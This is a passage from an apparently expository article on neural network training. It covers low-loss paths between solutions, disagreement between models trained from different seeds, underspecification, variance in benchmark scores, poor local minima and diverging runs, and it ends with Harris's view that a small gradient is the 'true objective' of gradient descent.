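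Extra width can also connect solutions that compute different functions. Suppose solution A uses only the first half of a wide hidden layer and solution B only the second half. Fading out A's outgoing weights while fading in B's gives the output $(1-s)f_A + s f_B$, with $s$ rising from 0 to 1. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the output, so

$$L \le (1-s)L_A + sL_B ,$$

and there is no barrier. Nothing in this argument requires A and B to agree on inputs outside the training data. Trained networks rarely leave half their neurons idle, but Kuditipudi and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks that still perform well after losing many of their neurons.

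Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, can also join regions. Zhao and colleagues find that adding a skip connection to a three-layer linear network with one neuron per layer reduces the number of connected components of the zero-loss set from four to three.

### AdamW and Muon

Different optimizers might still end in different regions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compare AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, with Muon, a newer one that adjusts whole weight matrices. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, AdamW can converge only to points where no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$ in size, and Muon only to points where no weight matrix stretches any input by more than a factor of $1/\lambda$. For sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, they prove that the zero-loss solutions within each limit form a connected set. Whether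 the AdamW set and the Muon set touch depends on the data and the weight decay.

In narrow networks the two optimizers can end in separate components. Zhang and colleagues construct a network with two hidden neurons and inputs that come in opposite pairs, $x$ and $-x$, all with nonzero targets. A ReLU neuron without a bias responds to at most one input of each pair, so both neurons are needed. To switch from $x$ to $-x$, a neuron must pass through a point where it responds to neither. The other neuron can respond to only one of them, so the network outputs 0 for the remaining input. If the target there is 1 or −1, half the squared error is ½. Zhang and colleagues choose the data so that the AdamW and Muon solutions differ by such a switch, and prove that every path between them reaches a loss of at least ½. Two spare neurons would remove this barrier, because they could produce the required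 outputs during the switch.

Zhang and colleagues found no such separation in practice. They trained small GPT-2 models on five text datasets. They then used the reorderings and rotations that Theus and colleagues had developed to align pairs of models trained with the same optimizer. Loss barriers on the straight line between the aligned models ranged from 0.18 to 0.45. A path with a single trained bend lowered them to between 0.01 and 0.06.

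A bent path also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model, with a validation loss between 3.48 and 3.55 at the reported points. The stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its effect over different directions, rose from 61 to 140 along the path in the layer examined. It hardly changed between models trained with the same optimizer.

### Two ways to recognize an image

Lubana and colleagues tested whether a low-loss curve can join networks that rely on different features of the input. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images in a position that depended on the category, so that a network could classify an image by finding the box and ignoring the object. They trained some networks on images with the box and others on images without it. When the box was in a random place, the networks trained without it did equally well, but the accuracy of those trained with it fell sharply.

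Quadratic curves joined the two kinds of network at low loss, but straight lines did not, even after permutation. A curve with low loss on one version of the images did not preserve behaviour on the other versions, so the networks along it responded differently to a misplaced box.

They conjecture that two networks rely on different features if no straight low-loss line joins them after accounting for symmetries. Like the one-basin conjecture, this is hard to refute. They do not claim the converse, which is false. For example, among the networks $wx + vx^2$ from the second section, a straight zero-loss line joins the different functions $x$ and $x^2$.

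Their fine-tuning experiments show how much two networks in the same basin can have in common. They trained ResNet-18 networks with the box in 60% of the images, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. In related experiments, fine-tuning at small learning rates usually left a network linearly connected to the original and still reliant on the box. They therefore also tried a method that deliberately creates a barrier on the line to the original network and makes the internal representations of images with and without the box more alike. Test accuracies were:

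| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | Fine-tuning with a forced barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Different object, original box | 90.1% | 8.75% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly reduced the network's reliance on the box, but fine-tuning with the forced barrier nearly eliminated it.

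### Two groups of text classifiers

The box was planted, and the networks had different training data. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found a similar division among networks that differed only in seed. They examined 100 copies of BERT, each fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The seed set the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

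For every pair of networks, they computed the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between the two, and used these values to sort the networks into a group of 88 and a group of 12. On ordinary test sentences, the larger group averaged 84.4% accuracy and the smaller 83.9%. The groups differed much more on sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning. For example, "the dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "the dog scared the cat". The shared words usually misled both groups, but the larger group was right on 30.1% of such pairs and the smaller on only 9.6%.

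The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On a task of recognizing paraphrases, the groups scored 0.436 and 0.424 on a test with scrambled sentences. On a grammar task, only one of 48 networks was separate from the others, and it generalized better than they did. RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pre-training, formed no clear groups. Sorting by plain distance between the weights also predicted generalization well, so the barriers may not cause the difference.

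When Juneja and colleagues allowed curves, they found paths of nearly constant loss between the two groups. The groups are therefore distinct if the target set requires straight lines, but they share a region if it allows curves. On the word-overlap examples, the loss rose to a peak along the curved paths, so the shared region also contains networks that handle word overlap worse than those at either end.

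### Paths and training runs

If $T_\varepsilon$ has only one component, every run with low loss reaches it, so requiring runs to reach the same region is no stricter than requiring low loss. Experiments suggest that standard networks are close to this case at ordinary cutoffs. The region can include networks that recognize objects and networks that detect a box, as well as the solutions of different optimizers, so runs from two seeds may both reach it and have little else in common. The target is more informative in narrow networks such as the two-neuron example, where low-loss solutions fall into separate components.

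A low-loss path is also weak evidence of where training goes. The gradient is zero on the curve $ab = 1$, so a run that has reached (2, 0.5) stays there, although a zero-loss path leads to (0.5, 2). Similarly, during fine-tuning on the paraphrase task, the text classifiers in the middle of the smaller group moved further into it, despite the low-loss curves leading out. Those near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted towards the larger group.

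A path also does not show that training would return to the region after a push. Training the bend of a curve only lowers the loss at points on the curve and does not test recovery. The method of Tian and colleagues comes closer to testing it, because each cycle pushes the weights slightly and then trains them. For ResNet-18, it used 35,000 cycles, which took 21 hours on one processor. Training kept bringing the loss back down but did not undo the pushes, which added up until the network reached the weights of another seed. This is evidence of recovery to low loss after very small pushes in a chosen direction, with the weights rescaled each time.

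Larger perturbations remain untested for this target. Kwok and colleagues found loss barriers between copies perturbed early in training, but they measured only along straight lines. Low-loss curves can connect even networks trained from unrelated seeds, so the perturbed copies probably lie in the same connected region.

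## Reaching the same function

Two networks can lie in the same region of low loss and still give different outputs for the same input. A target set based on the function contains every weight setting that computes the same function as the network from a reference run. To test whether another run has reached this set, an experimenter has to compare the two networks on a sample of inputs, and the result depends heavily on which inputs are chosen.

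### Which inputs to compare

The network $wx + vx^2$ can learn either $x$ or $x^2$ from the single training input 1. On new inputs similar to the training input, say between 0.9 and 1.1, these two functions differ by at most 0.11. At 10, far from the training input, they return 10 and 100. Two networks of this form give the same output on every input only if their weights are identical.

Each set of inputs defines a coarse-graining, which maps a network to the list of its outputs on that set. Adding inputs can split a class of networks but never merge two classes. Agreement on all possible inputs is therefore the strictest criterion, but nobody can check it for a real image classifier, because almost all possible images are meaningless static. Agreement on the training data is easy to reach when networks fit that data almost perfectly, as they do on CIFAR-10, because they all give the right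 answers. Most of the evidence concerns fresh data, either from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) or from a different source (out-of-distribution).

### Measuring disagreement

For classifiers $f$ and $g$ and a distribution of inputs $Q$, the rate of disagreement is

$$d_Q(f,g) = \Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[f(x)\neq g(x)\big].$$

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can still label individual items differently. If each labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 photographs, if they make the same ten mistakes, to 20, if their mistakes have no photograph in common. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), two seeds of a fine-tuned model both scored 0.039 on the same 1,000 test items but disagreed on 17 of them.

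*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that the disagreement between two trained networks often nearly equals their error rate, which would be 10% in the example. A short calculation shows when this happens. With two categories, let $q$ be the share of runs that put an image in the first category. Two independent runs then disagree on the image with probability $2q(1-q)$. Now suppose that, of all images with this value of $q$, a share $q$ really belongs to the first category. A run errs on such images with probability

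$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

which is the same number. The condition is called class-wise calibration. If 30% of runs call certain images cats, then 30% of those images must be cats. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, warn that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, and that checking it on new data requires the correct labels.

The rate of disagreement ignores how confident the networks are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities that two networks assign:

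$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)} .$$

The KL divergence between two networks' output distributions is zero only if the distributions are identical. If one network gives two categories probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both choose the first category, but the divergence is about 0.23. If one network instead gives them 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the networks choose different categories, although the divergence is only 0.0008.

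### Four phases in language models

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the KL divergence to follow language models through training. They took the Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues had trained, with five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. At checkpoints between step 0 and step 128,000, they gave all runs the same text and compared the predictions for the next token, a word or piece of a word, at 4,662 positions. They define convergence in a context $s$ as

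$$\mathrm{conv}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are runs with different seeds. Zero means identical predictions, and lower values mean less similar ones. Earlier studies had used correlations between predictions, which can mislead. Two untrained models both give every token nearly the same probability, so their distributions are almost equal, but the tiny deviations are random and hardly correlate.

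Averaged over contexts, convergence went through four phases:

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly uniform over all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Approach overall word frequencies, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Begin to depend on the context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly, depending on model size | Make better use of distant context |

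The loss fell throughout. Between steps 256 and 2,000, every run was therefore getting closer to the true distribution of the text while the runs moved away from each other. To see how this is possible, imagine a text with two equally common contexts and two possible next words. The first word follows the first context 90% of the time, and the second word follows the second context 90% of the time. Let two runs learn this in a different order:

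| Stage | Loss of each run | KL divergence between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both know only the word frequencies | 0.69 | 0 |
| One has learned the first context, the other the second | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Both have learned both contexts | 0.33 | 0 |

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that seeds acquire abilities at different times. Baherwani and colleagues tested ten Pythia seeds at each size on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The ability appeared abruptly, at a step that varied with the seed, when several attention heads began to draw on the right earlier tokens. Copying these attention patterns into the preceding checkpoint recovered most of the ability. On the repetition task, all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million weights, but some of the smaller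 models never did. Baherwani and colleagues did not measure divergence between seeds, but late learners catching up would explain a slow reconvergence.

Model size had a similar effect on convergence. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest mostly stayed about as far apart after the sharp divergence as they had been before training. The convergence measured at the largest size may even be too low, because four of the ten pairs drawn from the five seeds include seed 3. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified that seed's run at 410 million weights as one of two outliers with sudden spikes in the loss.

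A low enough loss would force all runs together. Fehlauer and colleagues note that models which fitted the distribution of the text perfectly would all be the same. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, extends this to imperfect models. If the losses of two runs exceed the lowest possible value by $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_\theta, p_{\theta'}) \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon'/2},$$

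where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two runs give to any set of next tokens. If both runs are within 0.02 of the minimum, this is at most 0.2. The bound holds on average over the text, so it says little about rare contexts.

The runs also differed most on rare words. Similarity levelled off at a fairly high value after step 256 for frequent tokens, but for infrequent tokens it fell sharply and ended below its level before training. Function words such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions converged better than nouns, adjectives and verbs. Nouns ended no more alike across seeds than they had started, while most verb forms did somewhat better. Tokens that were very easy for the fully trained model to predict converged strongly, but difficulty made little difference among the rest. A regression by Fehlauer and colleagues that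 included frequency, word class and model size supported these results.

Broadly the same phases appeared when models had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. BERT-type models also diverged and slowly reconverged, but they have no checkpoints before step 20,000, so the first two phases can't be observed. The study covers a small sample of mostly English text. The learning rate was also still rising during the early phases, which may have shaped them.

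Van der Wal and colleagues had compared the same family of models on multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. $\kappa$ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If the models choose four options equally often, the share of questions they answered identically fell from about 78% to 63%. Agreement on answers also fell while accuracy was improving, but it did not recover.

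### Familiar and unfamiliar sentences

McCoy, Min and Linzen had already shown the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned a hundred BERT networks, differing only in seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Juneja and colleagues later sorted these same networks by loss barriers.

On 9,815 new sentence pairs of the familiar kind, every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. All hundred were right on 6,526 pairs and all were wrong on 526, though the reference labels for some of those 526 are arguably incorrect. Two networks disagreed on 6.9% of pairs on average, less than half their error rate of about 16%. The equality between disagreement and error therefore fails here, because the networks shared too many mistakes.

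McCoy and colleagues then used sentences on which simple shortcuts, such as relying on shared words, fail. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. With an added prepositional phrase, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

The runs sometimes behaved alike even on unfamiliar sentences. When the first sentence was in the passive voice, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", every network scored between 0% and 4% on whether the senators helped the managers. Nearly all networks did well on most sentences for which the shortcuts give the right answer. So runs can agree far from the training data because they all follow the same rule, even if that rule is wrong.

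### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They distinguish underspecification, where the defect varies from run to run, from a conflict between the training data and the intended use, where every run should show the same defect. An example of such a conflict is a set of photographs in which doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, since a good classifier of those photographs will use the marks.

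In one example, D'Amour and colleagues used gradient descent to fit a simple epidemic model. The model has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period of $D$ days. Early infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and 4.5% in the second. They showed that the starting value of $D$ determines which forecast gradient descent returns.

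They then retrained full-size networks. Fifty ResNet-50 classifiers learned ImageNet from different seeds, and thirty copies of a larger pre-trained network called BiT went through fine-tuning on it. The test on unfamiliar data used ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings:

| | ResNet-50, error | ResNet-50, disagreement | BiT, error | BiT, disagreement |
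|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 48.0% | 25.3% |

Part of the increase comes from which categories were used. On ImageNet photographs from the categories that also appear in ObjectNet, disagreement was 24.5% for ResNet-50 and 9.4% for BiT. Difficulty also contributes, since networks that make more mistakes can disagree more often. High disagreement on hard images therefore does not by itself show that some runs have learned better rules than others.

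Differences in accuracy are better evidence. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points on heavily pixelated images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each version twenty times to judge the similarity of sentences. The networks all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on this task, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and American employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

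D'Amour and colleagues also checked how much variation would arise if errors fell on the networks at random. Chance could explain the spread on ImageNet but not on ObjectNet. For a classifier of skin conditions, accuracy varied more on individual skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of that because some groups were small.

### Noise from a finite test set

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, argues that chance explains nearly all of the variation in accuracy on data like the training set. He trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. To test whether some seeds produce better networks, he split the test images in half. The best quarter of the runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than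 average on the other.

His explanation is that runs make approximately independent errors. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. If a mistake on one image does not change the chance of a mistake on another, the variance of the error rate on $n$ images is

$$V_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess allows an estimate of how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images:

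$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\big(V_{\text{measured}} - V_{\text{ind}}\big).$$

The result is a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. For ImageNet, Jordan obtained 0.034.

His analysis concerns how many mistakes a network makes, not which ones. Multiplying $V_{\text{ind}}$ by $2n$ gives the share of images that one of two runs classifies correctly and the other doesn't. With 10,000 images, a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points corresponds to about 4.2%, or 420 images. The two runs have similar accuracies because each is right on roughly half of these images. So the error rate converges robustly even though the function still varies on ambiguous images.

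Jordan also found two exceptions, unstable training and unfamiliar data. When he fine-tuned two sizes of BERT to recognize paraphrases, the estimated true spread was 0.21 points for the smaller and 2.08 for the larger, whose training was unstable. The ImageNet classifiers had a true spread of 0.071 points on a newer test set meant to match ImageNet, but 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on sketches. With that spread, about one pair in every fifty runs would differ by more than a point on sketches. His results agree with those of D'Amour and colleagues about where seeds matter.

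### Larger language models

Training a large model many times is expensive, so studies usually compare few seeds or report only scores. Jordan's formula can still help interpret those scores. For a given average error rate $\bar\varepsilon$, $V_{\text{ind}}$ is at most $\bar\varepsilon(1-\bar\varepsilon)/n$, the sampling variance of a test with $n$ questions. If scores vary more than that between seeds, the errors can't be independent, and some runs must really be better than others at that kind of question.

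Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models of 7 billion weights that differed only in their initial weights. They report 95% confidence intervals for each test, and dividing these by 1.96 gives the sampling standard deviation. In percentage points:

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard deviation from sampling |
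|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| MMLU (exam questions), answers as text | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, answers as letters | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The first three rows are compatible with independent errors, but the last two are not. The two MMLU rows use the same models and questions, but in one version the models rate the text of each answer, and in the other they pick a letter from A to D. These models had not yet learned to pick the right letter more often than chance. A model that guesses may prefer one letter throughout, which would make its errors on different questions depend on each other. Changing only the input format can therefore change whether the seeds differ by more than chance.

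Later studies report similarly mixed results. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly on many tests, even with a fixed data order, but were relatively stable on HellaSwag and on the loss for Wikipedia text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models of 3 billion weights with and without a first stage of training on artificial data. Across three seeds, the extra stage always helped on HellaSwag, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) examines a model fine-tuned to reason in a language with little training data. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, which is more than independent errors can produce.

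Seeds can also determine whether a run learns a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the upper layers of the language model Qwen2.5 with random weights and trained it further, eighty times for each mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, runs of the model with half a billion weights fell into two groups. One scored near 0% because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss, so they are not a side effect of marking answers right or wrong.

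If half the runs acquire the skill, two randomly chosen runs have the same outcome 50% of the time, and if 90% do, 82% of the time. When exam questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all eighty runs learned the format. The model with 1.5 billion weights learned it reliably from the 10% mixture, but its runs split into two groups when exam questions were rarer. Runs of a larger model may therefore agree on skills that only some runs of a smaller model learn, but still differ on skills that the larger model can barely learn.

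### The inputs define the target

For a reference network $f^*$ and a tolerance $\delta$, one can write the target set as

$$T_{Q,\delta} = \{\theta : d_Q(f_\theta, f^*) \le \delta\}.$$

Changing $Q$ changes which weights belong to the target set, just as changing the loss cutoff does. If $Q$ contains mostly clear photographs, common words or ordinary sentence pairs, nearly all runs reach the target regardless of seed. If it consists of ambiguous photographs, rare words or sentences whose answers the training data leave open, many runs miss the target. Whether an input is unfamiliar matters less than whether the training data and the inductive bias together determine the answer, as the uniform failure on passive sentences shows.

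The same holds after a perturbation. When Jordan repeated the one-weight experiment of Summers and Dinneen with a long CIFAR-10 run, the changed network disagreed with the unchanged one on 5.14% of test images, while networks trained from unrelated seeds disagreed on 5.19%. If $Q$ contains all test images and the tolerance is 1%, training fails to return to the reference function after this tiny change. Training would pass if $Q$ contained only the images that practically every run classifies correctly, but since those images are chosen using the results, the test needs fresh runs.

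A representative sample can also conceal disagreement on rare inputs. Suppose two runs disagree on 5% of ordinary inputs and on 50% of some unusual kind that makes up 1% of the total. Their overall disagreement is

$$0.99\times 5\% + 0.01\times 50\% = 5.45\%.$$

With a tolerance of 6%, the two runs would count as the same, even if the unusual inputs were the ones where a model might cause harm. To distinguish the runs, an experimenter has to test those inputs separately, which requires knowing in advance what they are.

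## Reaching low loss, and the objective attributed to training

The loosest of the usual target sets contains every weight setting with low loss, whatever function it computes. Gradient descent comes with a guarantee of reaching a small gradient, which can be mistaken for a guarantee of reaching this set. Whether a run also ends with low loss depends on the network, the starting point and the step size.

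### Why the loss falls

Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity $\dot\theta = -\nabla L$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L\cdot\dot\theta = -\|\nabla L\|^2 \le 0 .$$

The loss never rises, and it stands still only where the gradient is zero. Because it can't go below zero, the total fall is limited:

$$\int_0^T \|\nabla L\|^2\,dt = L(0) - L(T) \le L(0).$$

At some moment before time $T$, the squared length of the gradient is therefore at most $L(0)/T$. For example, a two-weight network with loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, started at (0.1, 0.1), has an initial loss of 0.490, so the gradient's length drops to 0.07 or less at some point within 100 units of time. If the loss is smooth and the weights stay in a bounded region, the gradient converges to zero.

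None of this depends on how low the loss is when the gradient vanishes. In the two-weight network,

$$\|\nabla L\|^2 = 2(a^2+b^2)\,L .$$

The right side is zero when the loss is zero, but also at $a = b = 0$, where the loss is ½.

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, describes a condition under which a small gradient implies a small loss. The condition concerns a matrix $K$, which measures how changing the weights to correct the output for one training example affects the outputs for the others. With squared error, the vector $e$ of errors on the training examples obeys $\dot e = -Ke$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ stays above some $\lambda > 0$, the errors shrink at least as fast as $\exp(-\lambda t)$, and $\|\nabla L\|^2 \ge 2\lambda L$. In a sufficiently wide network, $K$ barely changes during training, so it is enough for the smallest eigenvalue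 to be well above zero at the start. In the two-weight network, $K$ is the single number $a^2+b^2$, which is zero at the origin.

Steps of finite size need a further condition. If the curvature of the loss along a step is at most $\beta$, then

$$L(\theta - \eta\nabla L) \le L(\theta) - \eta\left(1 - \tfrac{\eta\beta}{2}\right)\|\nabla L\|^2 ,$$

which guarantees a fall only if $\beta < 2/\eta$. Neural networks tend to train right at this limit. According to *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026), the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature in any direction, rises during training and then levels off near $2/\eta$. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. The loss can rise on single steps there while it falls over longer stretches, and some networks never reach a point of zero gradient at all.

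### How much the final loss varies

For language models with well-chosen settings, the final loss varies little between seeds. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, the standard deviation was 0.0027 for a model of 50 million weights at its best learning rate and batch size, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.3% in the typical probability of the correct next token. At higher learning rates or smaller batches, the spread was up to three times as large. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a model of 300 million weights trained on only 200 million tokens. Both papers used five runs per setting, which is enough to estimate the usual spread but could easily miss a rare bad run.

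The fifty runs of van der Wal and colleagues give a better chance of seeing one. They counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy, on four tasks that the models had learned to do better than chance, was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its model size. Only the two 410-million-weight runs with loss spikes, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the predictions of these two runs were unusually far from those of the other seeds.

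Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, but both were among the ten runs of the largest model. Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states using simple statistics of the weights, such as their average size. The two outlier runs left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped. This was of little use as an early warning, because forecasting final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

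Whether training reaches a low loss can also depend on the learning rate. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained a model of 111 million weights with five seeds per setting and found very little variation between seeds, except at the highest learning rate when it was held constant throughout. There the loss sometimes spiked, and runs that did not recover in time finished with a much higher loss.

### Narrow networks and bad starts

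Some runs get stuck. A single ReLU neuron shows how. Let the network compute $v\,\sigma(ux)$, with the right output 1 for the input 1. If $u$ starts out negative, the neuron returns 0 and its gradient is zero, so nothing changes and the loss stays at ½. If $u$ is positive but $u+v$ is negative, gradient flow lowers $u$ until the neuron switches off, with the same result. With initial weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, only 3/8 of starts avoid both fates. Adding neurons helps, because one good one is enough. With $m$ neurons, the share of runs that reach zero loss is

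$$1 - \left(\tfrac58\right)^m ,$$

which is 61% for two neurons, 90% for five and 99% for ten.

Larger networks also have traps in which every neuron is active. Safran and Shamir found them by training a "student" network to imitate a fixed "teacher" network of the same kind (*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, 2017). A student with at least as many neurons as the teacher can reach zero loss by copying it. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes up to 20 neurons, and stopped each run once the gradient was practically zero. When the student and teacher had the same number of neurons, and at least six each, many runs ended at a loss above 0.01. The share of such runs seemed to rise towards 100% as the networks grew. A computer-assisted proof confirmed that these end points lay next to true local minima. These failures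 were much rarer when the student had one extra neuron, and they saw none when it had two or more.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, explain where the stuck runs end up. They ran gradient flow from 10,000 starting points with a 17-neuron teacher. When the student also had 17 neurons, the final losses clustered at a few separate values. Each value corresponds to a particular number of student neurons pointing away from the teacher's. The other neurons adjust to compensate, which brings the gradient to zero and keeps the misaligned ones from turning around. When the student had 19 neurons, nearly all runs ended close to zero loss.

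Extra width does not remove every poor local minimum. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs one that persists however many neurons are added, because one of its neurons can be split into several with the same direction. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) argues that the remaining bad minima take up little volume and are slow to converge to, which may explain why training so seldom ends in them. But its proofs concern which minima exist and do not determine which ones a training run will reach.

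A network can also be too narrow to represent the best solution, which is a different problem from getting trapped. For networks that square their neurons' inputs, *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) finds that gradient flow reaches the global minimum above a threshold width, and that its end point depends on the width below that threshold.

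A bad initialization can keep a network of any width from reaching low loss. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) studies networks whose neurons raise their input to an even power $d$. For each neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $\alpha$, gradient flow keeps $\alpha^2 - \|w\|^2/d$ constant, much as it keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant in the two-weight network. If this quantity starts above zero, $\alpha$ can never reach zero, so its sign never changes. A network that starts with only positive outputs can then be confined to positive outputs, even if the target outputs include negative ones. Such initializations fill a region of positive volume at every width, but a random initialization is less likely to fall in it as the width grows.

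Standard initialization is not always safe either. In 2019, Steinwart observed that two-layer ReLU networks with a common initialization method often got stuck in bad local minima on data with a single input. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (2020) reports this observation as its motivation.

### Runs that diverge

A run can also fail by leaving the low-loss region. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 5.2 billion weights with 20 seeds per setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. On clean text at their usual learning rate of 0.0185, no run diverged at any size. This is good evidence against frequent failure, but all 20 runs would still succeed about 12% of the time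 if each run had a 10% chance of failing.

For a model of 540 million weights, none of the 20 runs diverged at a rate of 0.03 either, but some did at higher rates, up to 0.0525. Inserting random tokens into the text had a similar effect. In one set of four runs that differed only in seed, using a 1.3-billion-weight model and 15% noise, two diverged.

Size had the opposite effect from the one in the teacher–student experiments. At the same share of noise, larger models diverged more often, mainly because they were deeper. A model with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. Making models wider had little effect. A larger network may therefore have fewer poor minima to get stuck in but still be harder to keep stable.

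### Harris's small gradients

If a zero gradient is nearly guaranteed and low loss is not, one might conclude that gradient descent is really optimizing for a small gradient. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, argued this in the 2020 essay *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*. Updates stop exactly when the sum of the absolute slopes,

$$G(\theta) = \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}\right| ,$$

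is zero, and the larger this sum, the larger the update. Harris therefore called $G$ the "true objective" of gradient descent, and the loss the objective that its human designer has delegated to it.

On this view, two runs that stop at minima of different depth are equally successful by the objective of gradient descent, though one serves the designer better. Harris measured the difference by dividing the long-run change in the loss by the long-run change in $G$. For the two-weight network started at (0.1, 0.1), this ratio is about 2.5. When started at (0.1, −0.1), the network slides into the saddle at the origin, and the ratio is only 0.05. One consequence, which Harris found unintuitive, is that adding neurons makes small gradients a better guide to low loss without making gradient descent a more capable optimizer.

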